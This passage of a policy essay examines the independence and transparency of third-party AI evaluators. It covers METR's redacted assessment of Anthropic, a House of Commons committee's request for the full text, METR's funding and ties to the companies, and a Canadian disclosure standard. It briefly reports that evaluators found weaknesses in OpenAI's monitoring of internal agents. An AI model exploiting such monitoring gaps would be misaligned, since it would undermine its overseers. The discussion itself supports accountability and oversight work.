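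### Parliament asks for the missing pages

Showing the evidence to somebody who doesn't build AI also tests a claim of commercial secrecy. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full, unredacted assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the omitted information was highly commercially sensitive and could help other developers advance faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

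Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that commercial secrets were a reason not to publish the text, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He requested a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that the refusal reinforced concerns about companies putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne is right that a fear of helping competitors is a reason to keep a document from OpenAI or Google, but not from the committee. But every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and if Anthropic agreed, other legislatures would probably ask for the same thing. Even METR, a specialist organisation, has had trouble with security. Its *Updates* page reports that attackers stole one of its access keys earlier this year and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting committee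 members read the text in a supervised room without taking copies.

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British AI policy, including the lack of legal powers to examine models and of independent verification of safety claims. It praised the UK AI Security Institute's work but warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments differ.

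### How independent an embedded evaluator can be

Readers depend more on an evaluator's independence when it publishes less evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company gives evaluators internal access. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see nearly as much as its own staff and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It wants outsiders to understand its systems as well as it does. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, so it doesn't rely on METR alone.

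Anthropic's test of independence is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on the financial part. According to its page *About METR*, it is funded mainly by donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts made by or at the direction of frontier companies' employees. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it accepts large numbers of free tokens from the companies, and Anthropic supplied them for the November work.

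METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's case that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR objected that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose sample was too small and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It called the evidence in the document inadequate and agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since. When Anthropic planned corrections, METR published both its original review and an updated one, and told readers to rely on the original.

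Critics can still point to METR's ties to the companies, its size and its lack of authority. The ties concern access more than money. METR's team used Anthropic's equipment in Anthropic's offices, which is in tension with Anthropic's own rule about operational dependence. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR's *Updates* page lists seven evaluations or reviews of Anthropic's models, monitoring or risk reports, three of OpenAI's, and none that cover only Google's or only Meta's. A company that gives METR more access gets more scrutiny, but METR would also lose more of its work if that company withdrew access.

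METR is also small for the job. It lists 27 technical staff besides its leadership, and between late September and early November they published work on five subjects at two companies. A team of two or three people can easily miss something that a company of thousands knows. A second opinion would require another evaluator with the same access, and there are few candidates.

METR has no power to demand a document, delay a model or order a repair. It can only publish, within the limits it has agreed to. In its confidentiality policy, METR also tells staff not to comment on developers based on non-public information, and to leave sweeping statements about a developer to official communications. These rules are sensible for people who handle other companies' secrets, but if a company's executives misdescribed an unpublished finding, readers couldn't count on anyone at METR to contradict them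 promptly. An auditor required by law, as in Illinois from 2028, would at least have a right to be involved.

### Who may talk to the evaluator

An evaluator working inside a company depends on the company's staff, who know which systems are fragile and which documents are worth requesting. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and had found new weaknesses. Two people can test more in three weeks if the company's engineers tell them where to look.

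Employees who are unsure what they may discuss, or who fear for their jobs, might not mention something awkward to an evaluator. A redaction notice can't reveal this, because the evidence never reaches the draft. Contracts could protect staff by stating which subjects they may discuss with the evaluator and by letting the evaluator interview them without a manager present. The published report could then state these rules.

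### What Canada's institute would disclose

Canada's AI safety institute has proposed a general standard in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by the AAIMES Network, an international network of government evaluators. The institute recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default and publish, at a minimum, the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

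METR's November assessment meets much of this standard. METR published its purpose and range of estimates, and disclosed that it received free tokens but no payment. The assessment falls short on method because readers can't follow the reasoning from evidence they haven't seen. The Canadian institute wants other evaluators to be able to replicate the work where feasible, but the redactions prevent this.

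The institute accepts secrecy in three cases: data sets that contain dangerous information, attack methods that would help criminals, and test questions that developers might train on. It does not include commercial secrets, which were Anthropic's reason for secrecy in November. This may be more an oversight than a judgment, since the institute was mainly considering tests of models, which reveal much less about a company's business than a search of its internal records does.

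The institute's advice on audiences bears on Byrne's request. It would give more detail to developers and to trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, than to the public. Under that scheme, a parliamentary committee would have a reasonable claim to read what the public can't. For dangerous data sets, the institute also recommends that evaluators explain how they made and checked the data, perhaps with invented examples. METR's table of evidence it couldn't discuss serves a similar purpose.

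However, the institute's minimum has a gap when a report compares several companies. An evaluator could follow every item on the list and never mention that two developers had refused to take part or that another had left after seeing its score.

### A minimum public record

A confidential comparison could fill that gap without publishing any scores. The evaluator would publish the items below, most of which take a line or two.

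| What the evaluator publishes | Why readers need it | Compatible with a silent exit? |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers it invited | To tell a refusal from a missing invitation | Only if it doesn't also name those that declined |
| Which declined | To see how far the results represent the industry | Only if it doesn't also name those it invited |
| Which left, and whether they had seen their results | To spot a company that took the test and disliked its score | No |
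| Who could veto or redact the text, even if nobody did | To know what could be missing | Yes |
| What each company redacted, by subject and reason, and whether the findings depend on it | To know how much to take on trust | Only for companies that stayed |
| Who received the full results | To know whether anyone with the power to act has seen them | Only for companies that stayed |

The first two items conflict with a silent exit because readers can work out who left by elimination. Suppose an evaluator invites all five developers, publishes a report on Ash, Birch and Cedar, and states that Dogwood declined. Readers then know that Elm, the fifth, left. To keep its promise, the evaluator has to hide either the invitations or the refusals. It could instead publish one list of companies that "declined or left", but Elm might object to that too, because the list would show that it had chosen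 to stay out, though not whether it had seen a bad score first.

Failures in the last two items are harder to notice. A company that has withdrawn may already have a private report on its weaknesses, and the evaluator can't publicly disclose that the report exists. An evaluator could avoid this by letting developers withdraw without disclosure only before testing starts, when none of them has a score to hide.
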